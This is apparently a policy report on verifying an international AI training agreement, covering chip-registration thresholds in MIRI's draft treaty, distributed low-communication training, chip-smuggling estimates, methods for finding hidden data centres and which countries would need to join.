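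Power is a better measure, but it doesn't translate into a fixed amount of compute. According to Epoch AI, Amazon's New Carlisle site has 818,000 H100e and 1,037 megawatts for its computing equipment, or about 790 H100e per megawatt. Oracle's site for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas, has about 1,240 per megawatt. A 10-megawatt threshold would therefore leave out sites of up to 7,900 H100e with Amazon's mix of chips and 12,400 with Oracle's. Epoch AI also finds that the record for compute at a single site has doubled every seven months and the record for power every ten. If both trends continue, a 10-megawatt site at the frontier will hold twice as much compute in two years.

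A building rule also needs to define a site. Epoch AI treats buildings as one data centre if they are close together, usually within 10 kilometres, and share a hardware owner or facility operator, whether or not cables link them. This definition works for research, but an owner facing a 10-megawatt threshold could put 9 megawatts in each of several buildings under different names.

Under a cluster rule, it matters more whether the chips can work together. MIRI's draft treats chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the connections between their servers add up to more than 25 gigabits per second, or if they are networked to work on a job together. (A single network port on a modern AI server often runs at 400 gigabits per second.)

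The draft gives three eight-chip H100 servers in the same building as one example of a cluster above its threshold. If three unrelated companies each kept one such server in a shared data centre, the servers would appear to form a cluster that had to be registered, though no single server would be large enough. The duty to register it would have to fall on the building's operator.

### MIRI's case for tracking chips

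In their study of verification mechanisms, Scher and Lisa Thiergart of MIRI give three reasons for tracking chips instead of searching for data centres. The first is that a hidden site may be too small to find. A state that had learned to train across several sites could use clusters of 5,000 H100s. Each cluster would draw about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. By one estimate they cite, about 500 data centres worldwide already have more than 10 megawatts of capacity, so such a cluster wouldn't stand out.

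Their second reason is that the rules concern AI, which most data centres don't work on. They cite a 2024 estimate that more than 80% of data centres' electricity went to work other than AI. A rule based on buildings would send inspectors to banks and to sites that run classified government networks, where they would have to look for AI chips anyway. Finally, fewer than 20 factories make AI chips, so a regime could start its count there.

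The second reason has probably weakened since 2024, as AI has taken a growing share of new data centres. The other two still hold. Koopmanschap and Barten support both, finding that tracking new chips from the factory works in principle no matter how small the clusters of concern become, whereas searching for existing sites gets harder as the sites shrink. If the tracking worked perfectly, governments would need to search for hidden sites only once, when the agreement began.

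Scher and Thiergart still recommend watching data-centre construction as well as chips, and they think focusing on data centres may be enough for domestic law. That seems right, because a domestic regulator doesn't usually face a government helping to hide data centres.

To check that nobody is carrying out a large training run, Scher and Thiergart would first shorten the list of sites. Inspectors would exclude hardware that doesn't meet the US export rules' definition of an advanced chip, which considers a chip's total performance, its performance for its size and whether its maker markets it for data centres. They could then exclude sites with too few AI chips for a large run. Owners would report what they had, and inspectors would visit to confirm it. Only the owners of the remaining sites would have to show what their chips were doing.

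Excluding small sites is riskier, because several of them might be used together. Scher and Thiergart conclude that a regime facing a determined state may have to monitor even relatively small data centres.

### The thresholds in MIRI's draft agreement

The draft of November 2025 contains three training thresholds and one registration line.

| Term in the draft | Level | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Strict Threshold | 10^24 FLOP | Bans training runs above it |
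| Strict Post-training Threshold | 10^23 FLOP | Bans larger runs that further train an existing model |
| Monitored Threshold | 10^22 FLOP | Runs above it need a report in advance, approval and monitoring |
| Covered chip cluster | More than 16 H100-equivalents | The chips must be in a declared, monitored facility |

A cluster must be registered if it has "aggregate effective computing capacity or accelerator memory greater than 16 H100-equivalents", which for memory means more than 1,280 gigabytes. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, inspectors representing the United States and China must both give written approval at the site before training starts. The inspectors may see all the code and data.

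These thresholds are far below those in current laws. The Strict Threshold is a tenth of the EU's 10^25 FLOP and a hundredth of California's 10^26. It would have banned DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues chose a low number because nobody knows how large a training run must be to be dangerous, and because better algorithms will produce more capable models from the same amount of compute.

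Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each government must submit a register of its covered clusters. The register must list the location, type and number of the chips, how they are connected, and their serial numbers or other identifiers where these exist. The government must update it at least every 90 days. Companies can keep their chips, but companies with small clusters may have to move their chips to a larger monitored site and use them remotely.

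Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the world's stock grows at that rate, a register that is 90 days old omits about a fifth of the chips in existence. Factory records and transfer notices would have to account for those chips.

The 120-day deadline also conflicts with the draft's appendix. Under the appendix's timetable, governments find clusters above 10,000 H100e on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. They don't finish registering clusters between 16 and 100 H100e until the second year. Most of the compute would be registered long before most of the clusters. But many governments could be in breach of the main text's deadline for more than a year without trying to hide anything.

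### A year of training on 16 chips

A set of exactly 16 H100s stays off the register. At the working speed assumed earlier, it could perform about 2 × 10^23 FLOP in a year (16 chips × 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second × 3.15 × 10^7 seconds). Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit numbers and half the chip's peak speed, which gives 5 × 10^23 FLOP.

Both totals are below the Strict Threshold, which the cluster would take two to five years to reach. The totals are 20 to 50 times the Monitored Threshold, but the draft accepts the risk because models trained with 10^22 FLOP have so far appeared harmless.

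The bigger problem is the 10^23 FLOP limit on further training of existing models. An unregistered cluster could pass it in ten weeks to six months. The draft's explanation of the 16-chip line gives the time needed to reach 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, but not 10^23. To stop an unregistered cluster from passing this limit within a year, the line would have to be between three and eight H100s. Scher and colleagues mention eight as a possible future level.

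Better algorithms would make the threshold less effective every year. The draft cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. The table applies that rate to a year of training on 16 H100s.

| Start of the one-year run | Equivalent run with today's algorithms (FLOP) | Line that would keep the same capability out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 2–5 × 10^23 | 16 H100e |
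| In one year | 0.6–1.5 × 10^24 | 5.3 H100e |
| In two years | 1.8–4.5 × 10^24 | 1.8 H100e |
| In three years | 0.5–1.4 × 10^25 | 0.6 H100e |

A run that started in two years could therefore match one of about DeepSeek-V3's size today. In three years the registration line would have to be lower than a single H100, which no inspectorate could enforce. To address this, the draft would ban most research that makes training more efficient. If the ban reduced the yearly efficiency gain from 3-fold to 1.5-fold, the line would still be at nearly five H100s after three years. A low registration line therefore depends on controlling research as well as chips.

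### Which sites could be exempt?

MIRI's draft lets the treaty's technical body make exceptions for activities such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology, even when they involve training runs above the Strict Threshold. The chips used for these activities would still be on the register. Exempting an activity is safer than exempting a whole site, because an operator can change what its chips do.

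Scientific supercomputers can be large enough for frontier training. JUPITER, for example, has 24,000 GPUs. Covering these centres would mostly add little work, since they already record who ran which job, but weapons laboratories would object to inspections. As a possible compromise, inspectors could restrict the shorter number formats, since AI training mostly uses 16 bits or fewer while many physics simulations need 64. This would also limit scientists who use AI in their own research.

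Clusters that only serve customers use the same chips as training clusters, and detailed monitoring could expose customers' requests. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the connections between groups of chips instead. A group of 128 chips, for example, could have fast internal links but only enough outside bandwidth for text. It could answer questions, but it couldn't efficiently join other groups in a large training run. The group could still train by itself, and 128 H100s could perform about 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP in a year. This lighter treatment would therefore suit a regime with a limit of 10^26 FLOP, but not MIRI's limit of 10^24.

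Chips that can only do inference would be a stronger solution. Scher and Thiergart expect them to take at least two years to develop and test, and warn that a capable state might find ways around the restrictions.

Recommendation systems are harder to separate from training, because their operators keep retraining them on new data. A limit on connections that suited a chatbot could stop a recommendation system from working. But exempting every use outside frontier AI could leave more than half of the world's AI compute unmonitored, on Epoch AI's estimates. Declaring the chips and reporting large changes of use, as suggested earlier, would be safer than an exemption.

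Stored chips are easy to cover, since inspectors can count and seal the crates. Exempting them would leave a large gap. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s between July and September 2026, and it assumes in its data-centre estimates that about three months pass between a chip's sale and its use. A regime that counted only running chips could miss that entire quarter's shipments. A tenth of those chips could complete a 10^27 FLOP run in just under five months.

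Idle chips at working sites are harder to interpret. AI data centres typically use 60–80% of their power capacity on average because of idle time and maintenance, so a low meter reading doesn't show that an operator is hiding anything. The spare chips may still pose a risk, so they should stay on the register.

The choice between measuring memory and measuring speed matters for older chips. Nvidia's A100, the predecessor of the H100, is about a third as fast but can have the same 80 gigabytes of memory. Under the draft's memory test, 17 such A100s would be a covered cluster, although their combined speed is only about five H100e. The test could therefore cover many university laboratories. Reaching a limit of 10^26 FLOP in a 100-day run would take about 92,000 A100s, so under that limit small groups of them could safely be exempt, but larger stocks should stay on the register.

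Consumer hardware would be the most intrusive category to cover, because inspectors would have to enter homes and small businesses. According to MIRI's summary, most ordinary processors and GPUs outside data centres don't need monitoring for now, but the draft's definition of an AI chip may include other hardware that people can effectively repurpose. If the definition covered gaming cards with 24 gigabytes of memory, 54 of them in one building would exceed the threshold, and an animation studio could easily have that many.

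The risk of exempting consumer hardware is that someone might pool a very large number of graphics cards, as cryptocurrency miners have done. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblowers or intelligence agencies to notice this. It would probably be enough to watch for bulk purchases of consumer cards and otherwise exempt them.

### A high line or a low one

Choosing a threshold requires an estimate of how much compute exists. In late November 2026, Epoch AI's database covered 99 sites with 15.7 gigawatts of power for computing equipment. The five largest have about 1,100 H100 equivalents (H100e) per megawatt. At that ratio, all 99 sites would have roughly 17 million H100e, though this may be too high because smaller sites may use older chips. Epoch AI estimates that the database covers 46% of the world's AI compute, which would put the total at about 37 million H100e. The 90% range for coverage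 is 30–79%, so the total could be from 22 million to 57 million.

No public source lists every site, but the total computing capacity limits how many sites of a given size there can be. 37 million H100e could fill at most 370 sites of 100,000 each. The times in the table use the working speed assumed earlier.

| Registration line (H100e) | Most sites that could exceed it | Time for a site just below it to reach 10^26 FLOP | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
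|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 370 | 29 days | 7 hours |
| 10,000 | 3,700 | 290 days | 3 days |
| 1,000 | 37,000 | 8 years | 29 days |
| 100 | 370,000 | 79 years | 290 days |
| 16 | 2.3 million | 495 years | 5 years |

The actual numbers of sites are lower because the largest sites hold so much of the total computing capacity. Colossus 2 alone has almost as much as 15 sites of 100,000 H100e. Even so, the inspection workload depends heavily on the threshold. Monthly visits to 370 sites would take about 4,400 inspections a year, 50% more than the International Atomic Energy Agency carries out. With a threshold of 10,000 H100e, monthly visits could require as many as 44,000 inspections a year.

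Small sites also cost more to monitor relative to the value of their hardware. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya expects governments and companies to accept monitoring equipment only if it costs less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. Cankaya's design also needs cameras, sensors or guards to prevent tampering. Epoch AI's cost model puts the servers and network for a 100-megawatt site at $2.6 billion, so 1% would be $26 million. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and 1% of that would pay for about a week of around-the-clock guarding at $30 an hour.

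This is why MIRI's draft would move small clusters into larger sites. *The Closing Window* (2026) recommends acting earlier, by limiting direct chip sales to small buyers and encouraging them to rent from large data centres. That would make counting much easier, but it would also make universities and start-ups more dependent on a few large cloud companies.

A high threshold would cost less, but at 100,000 H100e, an unregistered site could complete a 10^26 FLOP run in a month. The threshold should therefore be based on the training limit and the longest unregistered run that governments would tolerate. For a limit of 10^26 FLOP and a run of one year, it would be about 7,900 H100e. Dividing by ten, in case owners link several sites, gives roughly 800 H100e.

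A regime with that limit could reasonably register clusters above 1,000 H100e, regularly inspect those above 10,000, and visit a random sample of the rest. MIRI's much lower threshold makes sense only with its much lower training limit.

Public data would help far more with the largest sites than with the rest. Epoch AI's database mostly covers American sites and generally leaves out those that opened before 2024. Its researchers say they may miss many sites below 100 megawatts. Even large sites can be hard to assess. Standard Amazon buildings can house tens of thousands of chips with no obvious cooling fans outside. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, the researchers initially misidentified the cooling equipment and got an unrealistic estimate of 1.5 gigawatts.

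Evidence about small clusters is weaker still. Scher and colleagues say relatively few facilities hold the vast majority of AI chips. They base their registration timetable on a curve fitted to data from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which covered only an estimated 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer performance in March 2025. Large clusters attract more publicity, so the curve may understate how much compute is in small ones. If Epoch AI's central estimate is right, about 20 million H100e are now at sites outside its database, enough to fill almost 700 data centres of 29,000 H100e each.

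## Could training take place at small, scattered or hidden sites?

The roughly 20 million H100e outside Epoch AI's database pose much less risk if nobody can use them together. The largest training runs have relied on big sites with fast internal connections, and outsiders can usually find such sites. Newer training methods need less communication between chips, so a developer could spread a run across more places. Governments also have trouble tracing chips that smugglers have already moved across borders.

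### Why training needs fast links

To train a large model quickly, a developer puts copies of it on many groups of chips. Each group processes different data and calculates a small correction to every weight. The groups then average their corrections before the next step, so the copies stay identical. For a model with a trillion weights, one set of corrections is about 1 terabyte even in a compact 8-bit format, and a step might last only ten seconds. Sending that through one 400-gigabit network port would take 20 seconds, so servers use several ports at once. Sending it over a 100-megabit internet connection would take about 22 hours.

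A model of this size is also too big for one chip, so the chips within a group must pass partial results to each other many times during each step. Keeping them in one building speeds up this exchange. Rahman (2026) points out in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that it also lets one team of technicians do the repairs.

### Training with fewer exchanges

Low-communication methods let the copies differ for a while. Researchers at Google DeepMind introduced the best-known one, DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), in 2023. It works in rounds:

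1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model.
2. Each site trains its copy on its own data for a set number of steps, without contacting the others.
3. Each site subtracts its new weights from the ones it started with. The difference summarises what its copy has learned.
4. The sites exchange these differences, average them, update the shared model and start again.

SparseLoCo, the subject of *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025), also makes each message much smaller. A site sends only the 64 largest changes from each block of 4,096 weights, using 2 bits for the size of each change and 12 bits for its position. This takes 896 bits, about 146 times fewer than the 131,072 bits needed to send the whole block at 32 bits per weight. The site saves most of what it didn't send and adds it to the next round, so small changes that keep recurring are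 eventually sent. If the sites exchange updates only every 30 steps, total traffic falls about 4,400-fold.

These savings make training less efficient, because the copies learn different things between exchanges. Rahman compares training to walking downhill in search of the lowest point. If two copies descend into neighbouring valleys, their average may be on the hill between them. This inefficiency tends to grow with the number of copies, and it was the largest source of wasted computing in most of the runs Rahman modelled.

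### What the largest public runs achieved

The largest public run of this kind produced Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion weights. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes how volunteers around the world trained it over the internet in return for blockchain rewards. Up to 20 copies of the model contributed to each round, each running on at least eight Nvidia B200 chips. The sites trained for 20 minutes, or 30 steps, then exchanged compressed updates for about 70 seconds, so they spent 94.5% of their time computing. The figure was 82% for INTELLECT-1, an earlier project with a much smaller model.

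The table compares Covenant-72B with other models that Lidin and colleagues tested. The compute figures use the rule of six operations per weight per token. MMLU is a multiple-choice test on which guessing would score about 25%.

| Model | Where it trained | Weights | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Over the internet | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | 32.7% |
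| Psyche Consilience | Over the internet | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B | Over the internet | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 67.1% |
| LLM360 K2 | Centralised cluster | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.5 × 10^23 | 65.5% |
| LLaMA-2-70B | Centralised cluster | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10^23 | 65.6% |

Covenant-72B did about as well as LLaMA-2-70B with little more than half the compute, though it did worse on some tests. This doesn't show that scattered training is as efficient as ordinary training, because LLaMA-2 dates from 2023 and developers have since learned to choose better training data. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fully controlled. A better test would train the same model on the same data in a single cluster.

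Many of the connections were probably faster than the paper's stated upload limit of 110 megabits per second. At that speed, a compressed update for 72 billion weights, which is about 2 gigabytes, would take more than two minutes to send, but the whole exchange took 70 seconds on average.

Covenant-72B is far below the frontier. Grok 4 used about 1,000 times as much compute. Epoch AI dates the first known model above 10^26 FLOP, more than 200 times Covenant-72B's compute, to February 2025. The project was also not secret, since it recruited participants openly and anyone could count them on the blockchain.

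The gap between training over the internet and frontier training doesn't seem to be closing. Between the reports on INTELLECT-1 in December 2024 and Covenant-72B in March 2026, the compute used in the largest run over the internet grew eightfold, or roughly fivefold a year, which is about the same pace as the frontier. But legal thresholds stay fixed, so if this pace continued, a run over the internet would pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in early 2028 and California's 10^26 in mid-2029. Two runs are very weak evidence for a trend, and according to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), it is unclear how well these methods can keep up with the largest companies.

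### How much slow links would delay a large run

As a safeguard, a regime could limit the speed of connections between groups of chips at sites that only serve customers. A limit of 10 megabytes per second for each rack (a cabinet of closely linked chips) might still allow an ordinary chatbot service.

Low-communication training would weaken this safeguard considerably. A rough estimate applies Covenant-72B's settings to a model with a trillion weights:

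- A full update at 32 bits per weight is 4 terabytes. Compressing it 146-fold leaves about 27 gigabytes.
- At 10 megabytes per second, a rack needs about 46 minutes to send it.
- If each step takes 10 seconds, the 30 steps between exchanges take 5 minutes.

A round would therefore take about 51 minutes instead of 5, so the limit would slow training about tenfold. A run that needed 100 days with fast links would take almost three years. A standard run that sent 1 terabyte after every step would need more than a day per step, making it about 10,000 times slower.

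Scher explains that when a limit on links makes communication take up more than 99% of a run's time, almost any reduction in communication speeds up the whole run. Better compression could therefore shorten the tenfold delay further.

The estimate could also be too optimistic about scattered training. No published run has used these methods near this scale, and a frontier data centre would need thousands of copies, not 20. The calculation counts only the time to send updates, but in the Covenant-72B run each site also downloaded the updates from all the others. With 1,000 racks, each rack would receive 27 terabytes per round unless the updates were averaged first.

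Limits on communication links would probably do less to slow reinforcement learning, because much of it is ordinary inference, which needs little communication. For this reason, *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* doubts that such limits would be effective by themselves. They would be more useful in a regime that also checked what the chips were doing.

### Why rules can't treat each site separately

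*Distributed and Decentralised Training* distinguishes training across several large data centres from decentralised training across many small sites. In the first case, the main difficulty is measuring the whole training run. Rahman cites a study of how 23 large data centres, joined by 4,800 kilometres of fibre-optic cable and drawing 10 gigawatts, could work on one run. Inspectors could see all of those sites, but they would underestimate the run's size if they assessed each site alone.

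Suppose a law requires sites with more than 10,000 H100e to register, and a company owns 20 sites with 9,000 each. None of the sites has to register, although the company has 180,000 H100e in total. With fast links between them, the sites could together perform 10^26 FLOP in 16 days. Even if training ran ten times slower, it would take only about 160 days.

A law should count all the chips that a company and its affiliates own or rent, wherever they are. European and Californian laws on training runs already avoid part of the problem of scattered sites, because they count a model's total compute however many sites the developer uses. The US chip-licensing rule also counts linked data centres together. These rules create the right duty, but a regulator still needs evidence from every site to check the developer's reported total.

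Decentralised training is harder to deal with because each site might fall below the registration threshold and look like any other small business. Rahman concludes from simulations that a determined developer could in principle exceed every current training threshold this way. That conclusion extrapolates far beyond small experiments. Most of the efficiency figures come from models with at most 16 billion weights and at most 16 copies, and Rahman calls the exact numbers above 10^26 FLOP very uncertain.

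Some sceptics think scattered training makes verification unworkable. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites the critic Mueller, who argues that AI computing is "just distributed computing" and that governing it would require total control over computers and networks. The paper considers this the strongest sceptical position in the literature. It warns that if scattered training keeps improving, governments could lose the ability to detect frontier training by physical means within a decade.

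Scattering training across small sites could undermine rules that depend on spotting large buildings more than it would undermine a register of chips, because scattered training wastes computing and so needs more chips for the same result. Someone would have to obtain all of those chips while keeping them off the register. Rahman therefore recommends combining chip registers with whistleblower programmes, inspections and ordinary intelligence work, and expects little from monitoring internet traffic.

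### How many chips have smugglers moved?

Chip smuggling into China, in breach of US export rules, is the best available evidence of how many chips can escape official notice. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100e by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate was about 3% of the world's AI computing power and perhaps a third of China's.

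The researchers made two estimates and combined them. For the first, they used court cases and press investigations to count chips that had left legitimate supply chains. Known cases added up to nearly 300,000 H100e. They lowered that figure to allow for false or exaggerated allegations, then raised it because they guessed that only about a quarter of smuggling comes to light. This gave 530,000 H100e.

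The other estimate was based on the market inside China. Its total of 700,000 was the number of sellers multiplied by the volume each probably handled, plus an allowance for buyers who arranged their own imports.

The first estimate relies heavily on two cases, which together make up almost 90% of the known total. In one, US prosecutors have accused several employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. In the other, according to Bloomberg, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Most of the allegations were unproven when Epoch AI published its estimate, and its model allows for the possibility that none of Megaspeed's missing chips reached China.

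Earlier studies reached broadly similar results. CNAS, a US security think tank, estimated in *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National* (2025) that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips had entered China illegally in 2024. The newsletter ChinaTalk later put the total through 2025 at the equivalent of 452,000 H100 chips. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS method.

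Smuggled chips aren't necessarily undeclared compute under a treaty, because China could report them to inspectors even though their export broke American law. It would have more reason to do so if the treaty protected their owners from punishment. Still, the figures show that sellers and customs officials can lose track of hundreds of thousands of chips, even when a powerful government is trying to stop the smuggling.

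### The share that a US-China agreement might miss

*Plan A*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, is the most detailed public scenario of a working US-China agreement. In it, the two countries make a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040. The project recommends this course but does not expect governments to follow it.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by someone who helped write the scenario, explains how the two governments would account for chips. They would control new supply through the few companies that design and make AI chips. They would find most existing chips in very large data centres and trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. They would then move the chips to licensed sites where each side could send auditors.

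The AI Futures Project's central estimate is that this would account for 98.5% of existing chips and miss 1.5%, with 0.1% missed at the optimistic end of its 80% range. That 1.5% is half the share that Epoch AI thinks smugglers moved into China by the end of 2025, so the agreement would have to work a good deal better than recent export controls. That is possible, since both governments would be helping with the search, but each would also be the main suspect in its own territory. *Plan A*'s list of further research calls the modelling of covert projects only a current best guess.

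Astral Codex Ten reports that a project using the hidden 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. This estimate is based on the idea that compute drives AI progress, so a project with a tiny share of the world's chips would advance slowly. The agreement would have to achieve its aims before the project reached that point.

Better algorithms could shorten that decade. *Plan A* would make AI research public, which would let a hidden project copy every published improvement. To limit this, the plan calls for permitted progress to come mainly from using more chips, which a hidden project couldn't copy.

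Chips that inspectors know about also pose a risk. Tom Davidson objects that the plan would build up a large stock of computing power that companies would not be allowed to use for the most sensitive research. If the agreement collapsed, they could quickly redirect it to that research. A government that expelled the inspectors would gain the use of far more chips than it could have hidden.

### What a small hidden share could compute

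A small percentage of the world's chips can still be a very large number. The world had roughly 20 million H100e at the end of 2025, and the previous section's central estimate for late November 2026 was 37 million. The table uses the working speed assumed earlier and supposes that fast links connect all the hidden chips.

| Share untracked | Hidden chips if the world has 20 million H100e | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP | Hidden chips if the world has 37 million H100e | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP | Time for a run the size of Grok 4's |
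|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 20,000 | 145 days | 37,000 | 78 days | 13 months |
| 1.5% | 300,000 | 10 days | 555,000 | 5 days | 26 days |
| 3% | 600,000 | 5 days | 1.1 million | 2.6 days | 13 days |

Even the best case in the AI Futures Project's range would therefore allow a secret run of 10^26 FLOP in less than three months. To rule out such a run within a year, inspectors would have to keep hidden compute below the 7,900 H100e calculated earlier. That is 0.02% of 37 million H100e, a fifth of the best-case estimate, and no plausible regime could guarantee so low a limit.

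As with training thresholds, how much hidden compute matters depends on the regime's purpose. If governments mainly worry that a rival will secretly get ahead, a project's share of the world's compute is the better measure. A project with 1.5% would find it hard to overtake developers using the rest, unless the agreement held those developers back for a long time. If governments fear a particular capability, such as help with designing a biological weapon, the number of chips matters more.

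Hidden chips would probably be spread across several sites. At the ratio of 1,100 H100e per megawatt used earlier, 555,000 H100e in one place would need about 500 megawatts before cooling, and a site that size would be very hard to hide. Smaller sites would be less conspicuous, but the links between them would be slower. If this made training ten times slower, the 37,000 chips in the 0.1% case would take more than two years to reach 10^26 FLOP, while the 555,000 in the 1.5% case would still take only 52 days.

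### How inspectors could find undeclared sites

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) is an early catalogue of ten ways to find undeclared sites and forbidden training runs. Five need little or no help from the suspected country: satellite and thermal images, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. Three are inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers. The last two depend on chips that report their location or their use.

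Sales and customs records supply figures for the kind of chip register described earlier. The Megaspeed case shows how comparing imports with an on-site count can reveal a gap. But small errors in these records would hide a small diversion. If the world has 37 million H100e and the records are wrong by 1%, the error is 370,000 H100e, ten times the hidden stock in the 0.1% case.

Satellites can detect cooling equipment, new power lines and heat. The International Atomic Energy Agency already uses satellite images to check what governments tell it and to plan inspections. These images are less reliable for sites that use less than about 10 megawatts.

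Energy data can reveal a site that uses far more power than its declared business should need. Economists have similarly questioned China's growth figures for periods when reported output rose faster than electricity use. Wasil and colleagues caution that rough power measurements may expose only large violations.

Intelligence agencies can intercept messages, recruit sources and follow payments. Banks could help by reporting unusual purchases of AI hardware, much as they now report suspected money laundering. In one US case from the early 2010s, a bank's report helped uncover an international bribery scheme and led the authorities to seize more than $100 million.

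Whistleblowers may know things that outside measurements can't show, such as who is really using a cluster. US financial regulators pay them 10–30% of the penalties that result from their information. In 2016, three people exposed Merrill Lynch's misuse of customers' money. The bank paid $415 million, and the whistleblowers received $83 million. Rewards like these would probably work better against companies than against secret state projects.

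### Why several methods work better than one

When each check covers a different kind of violation, a verification regime is only about as good as its weakest check. But using several methods to search for the same hidden site raises the chance of finding it, because any one of them can expose it. Wasil and colleagues compare these overlapping methods to slices of Swiss cheese, where one slice covers the holes in another.

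Suppose the methods have these chances of finding a particular site. The numbers are invented to show the calculation.

| Method | Chance of finding the site | Chance that this method and all those above it miss |
|---|---|---|
| Sales and customs records | 50% | 50% |
| Satellite images | 30% | 35% |
| Power data | 20% | 28% |
| Intelligence | 30% | 20% |
| Whistleblowers | 20% | 16% |

The five methods together find the site 84% of the time, while the best one alone finds it half the time. The combined figure assumes that the methods fail for unrelated reasons, but a site too small for satellites to spot may also have ordinary-looking power use. If power data found only sites that satellites would have found anyway, the combined chance would fall to 80%. A regime therefore gains most from adding a method that relies on a different kind of evidence.

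Epoch AI's smuggling study estimated the number of diverted chips in two ways. A count of diverted chips gave a 90% range of 180,000 to 1.6 million H100 equivalents, and a market estimate gave a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million. Combining them narrowed the range to 290,000 to 1.6 million. This narrower range may overstate the precision of the evidence, because some of the same cases appear in both sets of evidence and, as Epoch AI notes, averaging the two estimates itself narrows the range.

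A second source also helps inspectors decide which leads to check first. Suppose analysts screen 10,000 large industrial buildings and satellite images wrongly flag 2% of them, or 200 sites. If power records wrongly flag 5% of ordinary buildings for unrelated reasons, only about 10 of those 200 would appear on both lists. Inspectors could visit the sites on both lists first, but they shouldn't ignore the others, because a real hidden site might appear on only one.

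Rahman points out that a secret run is also more likely to be discovered the longer it continues. If all the detection methods together had a 5% chance each month of exposing an active project, they would catch a 78-day run about 12% of the time. If slow links between chips stretched that run to 780 days, the chance would rise to about 73%. Limiting those links could therefore be worthwhile even if it only delayed a forbidden run, provided that inspectors had the right to visit a suspicious site before the run finished.

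## Which countries must take part?

Inspectors can visit a suspicious site only if its host country lets them. A regime therefore needs more members than the few countries that train the best models, but each extra member is another government that must agree. The right number depends on how much computing power would remain outside the regime, and on how long outsiders would need to catch up with members that were restricting their own developers.

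### Four reasons a country matters

| Reason | Main examples | What its membership adds | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home of frontier developers | United States, China | Legal power over the people who plan training runs | Its developers carry on while others wait |
| Host of large data centres | United States, China, the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Malaysia | A right of entry for inspectors | Everyone knows where the chips are, but nobody may check them |
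| Maker of chips or chip-making machines | Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands, United States, Japan | Records of new chips and the power to withhold them | Non-members keep buying |
| Possible refuge | Countries with spare electricity, money and loose rules | A promise not to take in developers that leave the regime | Developers move there |

The United States belongs in the first three rows, and so, increasingly, does China. Taiwan matters mainly for TSMC's factories.

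Refuges are the hardest group to list, because a country can become one by changing its policy. Energy shortages and regulation were pushing AI companies to build abroad well before any government proposed strict limits on training, as Transformer reported. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) adds that some countries attract data centres with plentiful energy, quick permits and large subsidies. It also notes that location matters much less for training than for serving customers, because no customer is waiting for a reply during training. A developer could therefore move its training abroad and keep serving customers from home. But it would still need tens of thousands of chips, so the countries that make them could close most refuges by withholding them.

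### Where the compute is

No public register lists AI chips by country. The available figures measure different things.

| What the figure measures | United States | China | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of known GPU clusters, May 2025 | About 75% | 15% | About 10% |
| Ownership of AI chips | 71% for the five largest cloud and technology companies alone | About 11%, by power | The remainder |
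| Assumed ownership in 2031 | About 69% | 15% | 5% in Europe, 11% elsewhere |

The first row comes from Epoch AI, which found that Germany, Japan and France, long strong in scientific supercomputing, now play only marginal roles. Its data covered just 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputers. According to *US vs China*, a website that uses the same dataset, Epoch AI rounds its Chinese figures to one significant digit, so a true value of 15,000 might appear as 20,000.

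Counting chips by owner and by location can give very different results. An Amazon chip in Bahrain is American by owner and foreign by location. The Chinese and 2031 figures in the ownership rows come from Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which measures China's share in gigawatts. China's share of computing power is probably lower, because Huawei's chips generally do less work per watt. Smuggling makes the Chinese figure even less certain.

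The number of data centres in a country is a poor measure of its AI computing capacity, because most data centres do little AI work. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the number in the United States at 5,427, more than ten times as many as in any other country. Epoch AI now also uses customs and production records to estimate where chips are, in a database that its *Geopolitics of AI* lists as updated in November 2026. This should give better national figures, though customs records miss smuggled chips.

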